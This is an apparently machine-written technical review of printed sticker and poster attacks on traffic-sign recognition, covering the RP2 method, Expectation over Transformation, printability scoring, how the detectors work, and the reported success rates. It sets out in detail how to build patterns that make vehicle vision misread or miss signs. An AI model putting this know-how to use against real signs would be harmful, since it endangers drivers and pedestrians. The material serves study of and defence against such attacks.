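# Printed sticker and poster attacks on traffic-sign detectors: the RP2 method and its real-world limits

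## Background: how cameras read traffic signs and what a printed attack is

Driver-assistance and self-driving systems use traffic-sign recognition. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and a neural network finds and names the signs in each picture. The car can then show the speed limit on the dashboard, warn the driver or brake. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence that 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use such cameras.

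Since 2017, researchers have printed patterns that make such networks misread a sign, miss it, or report one that is not there. A sticker attack covers only part of a real sign with printed pieces. A poster attack covers or replaces the real sign with a full-size printed sign that contains the pattern. Most published results are frame success rates, the share of tested images or video frames in which the attack has its intended effect. A car captures many frames of a sign as it approaches, so a high frame success rate does not by itself mean that the car gets the sign wrong.

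### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture $x$ that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

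$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $f$ is the network, $n$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition only keeps the result a valid image. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a change that people could hardly see. The direction of the change matters much more than its size, so random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes of about 0.06, computed for the network under attack, reduced its accuracy to zero.

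Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Now shift every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have an average magnitude $m$, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. No single pixel has changed by more than $\epsilon$, but the total grows with the number of pixels. A colour picture of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 inputs, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$ the sum moves by about 19. Real networks are not one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and they turned it into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

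$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the error that training minimises, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel's value to increase the error. The attacker changes every pixel's value by one small step in that direction.

In these attacks, the attacker sets each pixel in an image file to an exact value and gives the file to the network. Someone who attacks a traffic sign controls only the sign's surface, and ink, daylight, distance, viewing angle and the camera all affect the pixels the network receives. Unlike attacks on files, physical attacks on signs therefore tend to make large changes to a small part of the picture.

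### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier assigns one label to an image already cropped to one object. For a tight crop of a stop sign, it computes a probability for each sign type it was trained on, perhaps 0.97 for "stop", and outputs the most probable type. Unless its designers have added a class for "nothing", it assigns a sign type even to an image with no sign.

A detector finds objects in a whole scene and gives each a box, a label and a confidence score. The scene might be a street with parked cars, a pedestrian and a stop sign thirty pixels wide near the right edge. The detector outputs a list of the objects it found, which may not include the stop sign.

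Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, gave several reasons why a detector is harder to attack than a classifier. An attack on a classifier has to shift only one set of probabilities, whereas a detector produces many overlapping candidate boxes, each with its own set. The sign can also appear anywhere in the image and at any size, and its position and size change as the car moves. The detector also processes the sign's surroundings, which can affect the result.

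### YOLO v2, step by step

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of one-stage detectors, which produce all boxes and labels in a single pass through one network. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) introduced the second version, the target of several sign attacks.

1. The network shrinks the picture by a factor of 32 along each side. An input of 608 by 608 pixels becomes a grid of 19 by 19, or 361 cells. (An input of 416 pixels gives 13 by 13.)
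2. Each cell produces 5 candidate boxes. Every box starts from one of five template shapes, which Redmon and Farhadi obtained by clustering the boxes in their training data.
3. Each box carries 5 values: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its width, its height, and a box confidence, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object and how well it fits.
4. Each box also carries 80 class scores, one for each kind of object in the model's vocabulary. "Stop sign" is one of them.
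5. A cell therefore holds $5 \times (5 + 80) = 425$ numbers, and the whole output is a block of $19 \times 19 \times 425$. It describes 1,805 boxes.
6. For each box, the software multiplies the box confidence by the highest class score and discards the box if the product falls below a confidence threshold.
7. Several neighbouring boxes usually fit the same sign. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next-best box that remains.

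The horizontal position of a box's centre is $b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x$, where $c_x$ is the position of the cell, $t_x$ is the raw network output, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The centre therefore cannot leave its cell. As a car drives towards a stop sign, the image of the sign drifts across the grid and different cells detect it, so a pattern that suppresses the output of one cell is of little use two seconds later.

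Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the threshold. A box with confidence 0.3 and a stop-sign score of 0.5 has a product of 0.15. The detector would not report this sign at a threshold of 0.25, which Eykholt and colleagues give as the default for YOLO v2, but would report it at 0.1, the threshold in their own experiments. A low threshold makes signs harder to hide and phantom signs easier to create, so hiding rates measured at different thresholds are not directly comparable.

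To hide a sign, an attacker must keep all 1,805 boxes below the threshold for "stop sign", because the detector reports the sign if even one box exceeds it. Non-maximum suppression removes only duplicates, so it doesn't help the attacker.

### Faster R-CNN and the detectors that came later

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that works in two stages. The first, a region proposal network, slides a small window over a condensed version of the picture and tests 9 reference boxes at each position (3 sizes in 3 shapes). It adjusts each box's coordinates and gives the box an "objectness" score, which separates objects from background without naming them. A picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels yields roughly 20,000 reference boxes. When two boxes overlap by more than 0.7 (the shared area divided by the combined area), non-maximum suppression removes the lower-scoring one.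 About 2,000 proposals remain, and in the standard test setting the best 300 go on to the second stage, which labels each region and refines its box.

An attacker can interfere at either stage. The pattern can lower the sign's objectness so that no proposal covers it, or it can cause a wrong label in the second stage. In the second case, the pattern has to cause a wrong label for every surviving proposal that covers the sign, and these proposals crop the sign differently.

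YOLO v2 was also faster in Redmon and Farhadi's comparison. It processed 40 pictures per second at one of its higher resolutions, compared with 7 for a common version of Faster R-CNN.

YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN are old detectors, but both are still used. The survey *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) describes YOLO v2 as a mainstream choice in industry, especially on devices with little computing power. The review *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists autonomous driving among the uses of Faster R-CNN. Attack researchers still test against both, along with newer detectors. *AdvSerial* (2026), a paper on printed patches that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras, covers YOLO v2, v3 and v5, Faster R-CNN and D-DETR. D-DETR is a detection transformer, which uses an attention mechanism to relate all parts of a picture to one another. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) covers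 only transformers. Attacks on the older detectors typically target region proposals, reference boxes or objectness scores. Transformers have none of these, and according to that paper the older attacks are much less effective against them. A success rate measured on YOLO v2 therefore applies to that detector and, less certainly, to related ones.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants

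Computing the gradient in the formulas above requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the pattern with full access to the target model, including its architecture and weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on one model, the surrogate, and uses it on another whose internals are unknown.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues were surprised to find that digit images altered to fool one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on entirely different examples. This transfer was uneven. Images computed for one of their small two-layer networks produced an error rate of only 6.6% in a slightly larger one, while those computed for the larger network produced 20.3% in the smaller one.

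Transfer between detectors is just as uneven in recent tests. In *AdvSerial*, a patch computed on YOLO v5 succeeded 87.05% of the time on YOLO v2, but patches computed on YOLO models succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time on Faster R-CNN. Transfer also depended on direction, with patches from the transformer succeeding about 74% of the time on YOLO models and patches from YOLO models succeeding between 16.19% and 61.90% of the time on the transformer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), by contrast, reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. The two papers use different methods to make their patches and both concern pedestrians, so they don't establish how sign attacks transfer, but their results make it hard to assume transfer for any pair of models that nobody has tested. This matters for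 real cars because their makers keep the software closed, and Wang and colleagues consider transfer the most realistic threat in that case.

Attackers can pursue three goals:

- **Misclassification.** The model reports the sign with a wrong label, for example a stop sign as a speed limit. Against a plain classifier this is the only goal available.
- **Hiding.** The detector fails to report a real sign. Eykholt and colleagues call this a disappearance attack.
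- **Appearing.** The detector reports a sign that is not there. Their name for it is a creation attack.

To hide a sign, an attacker must keep the score of every box that could detect it below the threshold, whereas making a sign appear takes only one box above the threshold. A hidden stop sign can lead a car into cross traffic, while a phantom sign can make it brake unnecessarily. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a pattern on a motorway that a car's software mistakes for a 5 km/h speed limit sign. They also point out that such a pattern can be put on a billboard or the back of a van, so the attacker need not touch a real sign.

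### From the file to the printed page

Before anyone tried printed attacks on traffic signs, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed. They altered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, so that the Inception v3 classifier would mislabel them. They printed the results on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the pages with a phone. Their software used codes in the corners of each page to find, straighten and crop the pictures, which the classifier then labelled.

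They compared three white-box methods. The "fast" method is the single gradient step described above. The "basic iterative" method takes many smaller steps. The "least-likely class" method also takes many steps, but towards the label the network gives the lowest probability. For each method, they computed a destruction rate, which is the share of images that fooled the network as files but that it labelled correctly after printing and photographing, out of all those that fooled it as files. The table gives the results for randomly chosen images, with no pixel value changed by more than 16 on the scale from 0 to 255.

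| Method | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of the printouts | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Accuracy on photographs of unaltered pictures was between 71% and 80%, so all three methods still lowered it after printing. But their order reversed, and the method that was nearly perfect on files became the weakest once its images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the iterative methods using subtle combinations of pixel values, which are lost in the photograph. In separate tests on files, changing the brightness or contrast of the altered images did little to stop them from fooling the classifier. Blur, noise and JPEG compression had more effect, and stopped up to 80% to 90% of the images from the iterative methods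 from working.

The team tested under easy conditions, in normal indoor light with the phone held roughly straight above the page, and software removed most of the remaining perspective before the classifier ran. Each experiment used 102 images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with a newer phone and reports results less favourable to the attacker. Printing destroyed ordinary perturbations, including those from the fast method, and perturbations worked only when the attack accounted for printing and photographing during the computation. The two papers' results differ on how much survives when the attack does not account for these steps. Neither paper gives evidence that a faint pattern would survive on a sign at thirty metres.

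### Expectation over Transformation

The remedy is to put the changes of view into the optimisation itself. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. An ordinary attack looks for an image $x'$ that gets the target label in one exact view. EOT looks for an image that gets it on average over many randomly sampled views:

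$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \Big( \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] \Big)$$

$T$ is the set of transformations the attacker expects, such as rotations, shifts, camera noise and changes of size or brightness, along with how often each occurs. $t$ is one transformation drawn at random from $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. The first term is the average log-probability of the label the attacker wants. The second is the average visible difference $d$ between the altered and original objects, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The attacker searches for the pattern that best produces the wanted label across these transformations while keeping the visible change small.

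The program can't compute the average exactly, so at each step it draws a few new transformations, applies them to the current pattern, computes the gradient through each one, and adjusts the pattern in the direction of the average gradient. Every transformation must therefore be differentiable, as rotation, scaling and brightness changes are.

Athalye and his co-authors used the method to alter 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time. They then added lighting and the 3D printer's colour errors to the transformations, computed surface patterns for a turtle and a baseball, and had both objects made. They took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and correctly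 in 10.

The wider the range of transformations EOT covers, the more the object has to be changed, which is one reason patterns meant for the road are easy to see. EOT also doesn't guarantee that the attack will work from views outside that range. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues sampled sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way. The change in size is much larger on the road, where a sign appears four times as wide to a car's camera at 10 metres as at 40.

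Researchers also disagreed about where the views should come from. Athalye's team generated theirs by computer. At the same time, another group used real photographs to develop Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a method that optimises one masked, printable pattern over many views of a sign. Athalye and his co-authors objected that this takes many photographs of each object and does not extend to three-dimensional objects. The second objection matters little for traffic signs, which are flat. The RP2 group answered that purely synthetic views can miss subtleties of the physical world, and they combined their photographs with computer-generated changes, such as different lighting.

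## RP2 against sign classifiers, 2017 to 2018

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs so that a classifier would label them as speed limit signs. The team came from the University of Washington, the University of Michigan, Stony Brook University and the University of California, Berkeley. They kept revising the paper until its publication in 2018 and added some parts, such as the cropping test, late.

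An attacker on the road can alter only the sign itself. Signs have few colours and large plain areas, so a pattern is harder to conceal on one than in a cluttered photograph. The RP2 team therefore gave up on invisible changes and aimed for ones that a passer-by would take for fading, graffiti or abstract art, though they did not test this on people.

They trained the target classifiers themselves and had full access to them, so all their results are for white-box attacks.

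### The objective, term by term

The starting point is an attack on one image. Let $x$ be a photograph of a stop sign, $\delta$ the change to its pixels, and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants, for example "Speed Limit 45". The attacker looks for the $\delta$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|\delta\|_p + J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y^*\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, and $J$ measures how far its output is from the label the attacker wants, so a small $J$ means the classifier confidently predicts that label. The first term measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets its weight, as in Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Increasing $\lambda$ makes the pattern harder to see but also weaker, so it may fail.

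A pattern computed this way is suited to one photograph, so RP2 replaces the single loss with an average over many views of the same sign. Suppose there are two views, and $J$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the wanted label, a common choice. A pattern that gives that label a probability of 0.99 in the first view and 0.01 in the second has losses of about 0.01 and 4.61, which average 2.31. Another pattern gives it a probability of only 0.6 in each view, but has an average loss of 0.51. The optimiser selects the second pattern because a very low probability in one view raises the average loss far more than near-certainty in the other lowers it.

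The pattern also has to match the sign's shape and position in each photograph. From 60 degrees to one side, a sign and anything printed on it appear half as wide as they do from the front. An alignment function $T_i$ gives the pattern the same geometric change that the sign undergoes in photograph $i$. The 2017 drafts had no such function, and their objective added the pattern at the same pixels of every cropped photograph.

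A mask $M_x$ restricts the pattern $\delta$ to chosen parts of the sign. The mask is a grid the size of the image, with ones where the pattern may go and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying $\delta$ by it removes every change outside the permitted area. A mask that covers the whole sign but nothing around it gives a poster attack, and one that covers only a few patches gives a sticker attack.

The complete objective is

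$$\arg\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

where $X^V$ is the collection of views from which the program draws each $x_i$, and NPS is the non-printability score, a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

As in EOT, the program adjusts the pattern in many small steps, here with a standard optimiser called Adam. It uses one $\delta$ for all the views because the attacker can print only one pattern.

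### Real photographs compared with synthetic views

EOT uses only computer-generated views. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that capturing the true distribution of physical conditions would require modelling all the physics, so they optimised over an approximation.

The RP2 team photographed the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. They used 34 of these photographs in the poster experiments, none from the classifier's training or test data. In a photograph, a distant sign is smaller, and it may also be blurrier and have different colours after the camera's automatic processing. A program that varies size, blur and colour separately may never produce the combinations found in real photographs.

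However, photographs cover only the conditions in which someone took them. Evtimov and colleagues added computer-generated changes to theirs, but their stickers still often failed when the camera was closer than about 5 feet. They explained that they had computed the pattern for greater distances, and suggested adding closer photographs. Synthetic views have the same limitation, but researchers can extend their range by changing the program, without returning to the sign. Neither team tried both kinds of sampling on the same sign, so their results don't show how much the real photographs contributed.

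### The non-printability score

An optimiser can choose any colour that a file can store, but a printer produces a smaller range. If the pattern depends on a colour outside that range, the printer substitutes another one and the pattern may stop working. In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, met this problem when they printed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. They introduced a score that RP2 took over:

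$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p \in \delta} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat p - p'|$$

$P$ is a list of printable colours, and $\hat p$ is the colour of one pixel in the pattern. For each pixel, the program multiplies together the distances between $\hat p$ and every colour in $P$. If the pixel matches a colour in $P$, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. The program then adds up the products for all pixels.

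Take a printer that can produce only three greys, with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), and a pattern of three pixels:

- A pixel of 0.5 scores $0.4 \times 0 \times 0.4 = 0$.
- A pixel of 0.7 scores $0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.024$.
- A pixel of 1.0 scores $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.045$.

The pattern's score is 0.069. The optimiser can lower it by moving the second and third pixels towards printable greys, provided the classification loss doesn't rise by more than the score falls.

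The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives a different formula for the same score, which sums each pixel's squared distance to the nearest printable colour. The three pixels then score 0, 0.04 and 0.01. Pure white is the worst of the three in the product version because it is far from most of the listed colours, but it scores better than the 0.7 grey in the nearest-colour version because one listed colour is close to it. The nearest-colour ranking better reflects printing, where one close substitute is enough.

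Both versions depend on the list of printable colours. Sharif's team printed a palette, photographed it and treated the colours in the photograph as printable, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). A list made this way is specific to the printer, paper and camera used. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a paper on printed patterns seen from the air, criticises using a fixed reference palette when researchers could measure their own printer.

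The score did not solve a related problem with white. The RP2 team's best stickers came out of the optimisation as solid black and white, but cameras did not record the white of ordinary paper as full white. The team attributed this to the cameras' automatic white balance, which an attacker doesn't control. They changed the sticker material after seeing the first photographs, and the reported success rates include that correction.

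### Choosing where the stickers go

For their first sticker attack, the team shaped the mask like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" so that it would look like graffiti. The attack worked less well than the poster, and they suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the classifier.

RP2 then uses the optimiser to find the influential parts in two passes, which differ in how they measure the size of the change. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes of all pixels. The L2 norm squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. A pattern that changes one pixel by 0.8 and a pattern that changes sixteen pixels by 0.2 each both have an L2 norm of 0.8, but the first has an L1 norm of 0.8 and the second has an L1 norm of 3.2. An optimiser keeping the L1 norm small therefore makes large changes to a few pixels and leaves the rest alone.

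In the first pass, the mask covered the whole sign, and an L1 penalty shrank the pattern to several small regions. The team drew rectangles over those regions and used them as the mask for the second pass. This pass computed the final pattern with an L2 penalty. There was no longer any reason to limit the number of changed pixels inside the rectangles, and the changes became so large that the pixels turned fully black or white.

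On the first of the two classifiers, the stickers with the new mask succeeded in every stationary view, compared with two-thirds for the lettering. Evtimov and colleagues credited the position of the rectangles. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position. The rectangles also differed from the lettering in shape and area, and the team enlarged them by hand after noticing that they shrank too much when software resized pictures taken from the side.

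Later work supports the broader idea that several well-placed stickers make a strong attack. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) compares several attack methods on sign classifiers, and a variant of RP2 with multiple stickers outperformed the others. The attacks were tested only on digital images, and according to the paper, errors in making and photographing real stickers would probably weaken them.

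RP2 also computes a separate pattern for each kind of sign. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) instead searches for one arrangement of plain stickers that works on many signs.

### The two classifiers and the two tests

The team found no public classifier for American signs, so they trained one, LISA-CNN, on the LISA collection of American road-sign pictures. They kept the 17 sign types with the most examples, out of 47, which gave them 4,083 training pictures and 1,387 test pictures. The training set had 500 pictures of stop signs but only 114 of Speed Limit 45 signs, the target label in most of the attacks. They resized every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. LISA-CNN labelled 91% of the test pictures correctly.

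The second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, modified to include American stop signs. Its accuracy was 95.7%.

These networks are small. Athalye and colleagues criticized concurrent work on flat images for offering only "a small number of data points on nonstandard classifiers". That criticism is fair about how widely the results apply, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that a printed pattern can keep working as the camera moves.

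There was no standard way to test a physical attack, so the team designed one with two parts.

**The stationary test.** Someone photographed the sign with a phone from 15 combinations of distance and angle:

| Distance | Angles from straight ahead |
|---|---|
| 5 feet (1.5 m) | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| 10 feet (3 m) | 0°, 15°, 30° |
| 15 feet (4.6 m) | 0°, 15° |
| 20 feet (6.1 m) | 0°, 15° |
| 25, 30 and 40 feet (7.6, 9.1 and 12.2 m) | 0° |

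The camera stayed at about the same height throughout. For each combination the team photographed the altered sign and a clean one, cropped both pictures to the sign, and resized them for the classifier. They then computed

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(\mathcal{A}(c)^{d,g}) = y^* \text{ and } f_\theta(c^{d,g}) = y\big]}{\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(c^{d,g}) = y\big]}$$

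where $c^{d,g}$ is the picture of the clean sign at distance $d$ and angle $g$, $\mathcal{A}(c)^{d,g}$ is the matching picture of the altered sign, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts only the views in which the classifier labels the clean sign correctly. If it had failed on the clean sign in 3 of the 15 views, those views would drop out, and 9 successes in the remaining 12 would give 75%. This stops an attack from gaining credit for errors that the classifier makes anyway.

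For the poster attacks, the team also photographed full-size printed signs without any pattern. The classifier labelled all of them correctly, so printing alone did not cause the errors.

For the drive-by test, the team fixed a phone inside a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign, and drove towards it in a straight line at 0 to 20 mph (32 km/h). They took every tenth frame, cropped it, and applied the same formula. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference. They ran the tests in a mostly empty car park, with a team member holding a sign that the team owned.

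### Results from the stationary test

The target label for the stop sign was Speed Limit 45 on LISA-CNN and Speed Limit 80 on GTSRB-CNN, and the target label for the Right Turn sign was Stop. The count of successes with a confidence of at least 0.5 comes from the confidence values that Evtimov and colleagues published for each view.

| Attack | Classifier | Views given the target label | Of these, confidence of at least 0.5 |
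|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 15 |
| Poster of a Right Turn sign, only the arrow altered | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | 1 |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | 8 |
| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 11 |
| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 12 |

The stop-sign poster was the strongest attack on LISA-CNN. Its pattern covered the whole sign and looked like fading, and the classifier's average confidence in the wrong label was 80.51%. The team attributed the poster's strength to the number of pixels it changed. When software shrinks the image of a distant sign, small stickers blend into their surroundings, but enough of a large pattern remains to mislead the classifier.

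The graffiti stickers failed only at close range. They succeeded in 1 of 5 views at 5 feet, 2 of 3 views at 10 feet, and all 7 views from 15 to 40 feet. The failure at 10 feet was at an angle of 30 degrees. In one of the five failures the classifier chose "Yield", which was wrong but not the attack's target, so it mislabelled the sign in 11 of 15 views, or 73.33%.

The headline figure of 66.67% depends heavily on the choice of views, a third of which were from 5 feet away. Weighting the seven distances equally would give about 84% from the same photographs. Neither figure is the chance that a car would misread the sign, because a car doesn't spend a third of its approach 5 feet from the sign.

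The sticker attack on GTSRB-CNN failed at 5 feet and 45 degrees, at 10 feet and 15 degrees, and at 15 feet and 15 degrees, but succeeded in all seven views from straight ahead. At 15 feet, the classifier predicted "Speed Limit 80" with 98% confidence from straight ahead and "Stop" with 90% confidence from 15 degrees to the side. At 20 feet and 15 degrees, it again predicted "Speed Limit 80", with 97% confidence. The attack did not weaken gradually as the angle grew, so success in two neighbouring views doesn't guarantee success between them.

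The Right Turn result is the weakest in the table, although its success rate was higher than that of the graffiti attack. The team had used a larger $\lambda$ and a mask covering only the arrow to keep the change faint. LISA-CNN never labelled the sign correctly, but its confidence in the top label ranged from only 0.13 to 0.52. At 5 feet and 30 degrees, the top label was "Stop" at 0.13, tied with "Yield" to two decimal places. The team suggested that warning signs look so alike that a small change is enough to confuse the classifier.

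A classifier that must choose among 17 labels always outputs one, even when its confidence is low. Vehicle software could ignore labels below some confidence, and a cut-off of 0.5 would remove nearly all the false stop signs in the Right Turn test. The cut-off would help less with an altered stop sign, because discarding an uncertain "Speed Limit 45" prevents the car from acting on the wrong speed but still leaves the stop sign unrecognised.

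Each percentage also comes from only 15 photographs. Even if the views were independent random samples, an attack that works 82% of the time would fool the classifier in all 15 about once in twenty tests.

### Results from a moving car

The team filmed two runs past each sign. LISA-CNN labelled the clean stop sign correctly in every sampled frame. With the poster, it gave the target label in all 37 frames, and with the abstract-art stickers, in 28 of 33 (84.8%). With the stickers made for GTSRB-CNN, that classifier gave the target label in 28 of 32 frames (87.5%).

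The team examined the failures and found that both classifiers recognised the stop sign at distances below roughly 5 feet. LISA-CNN's margin had already been narrow in the stationary test at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where its confidence was 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for the stop sign.

Evtimov and colleagues argued that these failures don't make the attack less serious, because a car so close to the sign has no time left to react. By their figures, a car at 10 mph needs at least 5 feet to stop. This is a good argument. Simple voting over frames would also have failed in this test, because the correct frames came at the end, after a long run of wrong ones, instead of being spread along the whole approach.

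Stopping distance limits what the stationary test can show. By the team's figures, a car at 30 mph needs about 45 feet to stop, but all 15 photographs were taken from 40 feet or closer. Only the video covers the distances at which such a car's software would have to classify the sign, and the team drove at no more than 20 mph.

The 33 sampled frames also cover only about 11 seconds of video across both runs, assuming 30 frames per second, a usual rate for a phone. Neighbouring frames show the same stickers in nearly the same light and from nearly the same direction, so they provide much less evidence than 33 separate encounters with a sign.

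### Light and cropping

The team did not control the light, which ranged from indoor lighting to daylight, and did not compare the same sign in sun, in shade and at night. The success rates therefore show that the patterns worked in the light that was present, but not which kinds of light would make them fail. The difficulty with white paper suggests that light and camera settings matter, since half of the abstract-art pattern depended on the camera recording white as white. Nothing obstructed the view of the signs except the car's windscreen.

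A bigger weakness is that, in all the results above, a person cropped each picture to the sign before the classifier received it. The team did this to match the test pictures to those they had given RP2, but it removed a source of variation that road cameras can't avoid.

The crop matters because it changes where a sticker appears in the classifier's input. The stop sign was 30 inches wide and LISA-CNN's input image was 32 pixels wide, so in a tight crop one pixel covers slightly less than an inch of the sign. If the crop leaves a margin of one-tenth of the sign's width on each side, the sign shrinks to about 27 pixels, and anything near its edge moves inward by almost 3 pixels. A sticker a few inches wide covers only a few pixels, so this shift can move it away from where the optimiser placed it. Resizing also blends the sticker's edges with the surrounding colours.

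Evtimov and colleagues later repeated the test of the abstract-art stickers with pseudo-random crops, which ensured only that most of the sign was in the picture. The share of pictures classified as the target label fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still mislabeled 90% of the pictures, and GTSRB-CNN mislabeled all of them.

The stickers remained good at preventing the label "Stop" but lost much of their control over which label replaced it. For an attacker who only wants a car to ignore a stop sign, the relevant figure is the overall rate of mislabelling. GTSRB-CNN mislabelled the sign in 13 of 15 stationary views (87%) with hand-made crops and in 100% with looser crops. However, a poor crop can cause an error by itself, so some of the errors in the second test may come from the crops rather than the stickers.

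In a car, a detector would have to supply the cropped image of the sign, but the team had computed these patterns without accounting for one.

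## The same signs shown to YOLO and Faster R-CNN, 2017

Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign published three papers in 2017 on whether printed stop signs can fool a detector. In July they doubted that existing attacks would keep working as a car moved. In October, after RP2 had appeared, they found that RP2's signs did not fool two standard detectors. In December they reported printing a stop sign that fooled one of those detectors under some conditions.

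### July: patterns computed on single photographs

In their July 2017 paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues used three existing methods: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, and L-BFGS, the optimiser Szegedy used for early adversarial examples. Each method computed its pattern from one photograph. To give the attacks a good chance, the team let the fast method change each pixel value by 51 on a 0–255 scale, about three times the limit in Kurakin's printing test.

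They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car. They cropped the sign out of 100 of these and computed patterns to fool YOLO. For another 30, they computed patterns to fool a traffic-sign classifier they had trained. They then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper, photographed the pages from two distances, and ran YOLO on the photographs. If the sign fills the width of the page, photographing it from 1.5 metres is equivalent to photographing a 30-inch stop sign from about 5.4 metres.

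| Printed sign | Detected by YOLO from 0.5 m | Detected by YOLO from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (set of 100) | 65% | 28% |
| Fast, computed against YOLO | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative, computed against YOLO | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, computed against YOLO | 34% | 33% |
| Clean (set of 30) | 67% | 30% |
| Fast, computed against the classifier | 47% | 7% |
| Iterative, computed against the classifier | 40% | 20% |
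| L-BFGS, computed against the classifier | 67% | 34% |

The iterative patterns computed against YOLO cut detection by more than half at 0.5 metres, but at 1.5 metres YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as clean ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that an altered sign works only within a small range of distances, so a car that takes a majority vote over its frames would still recognise it.

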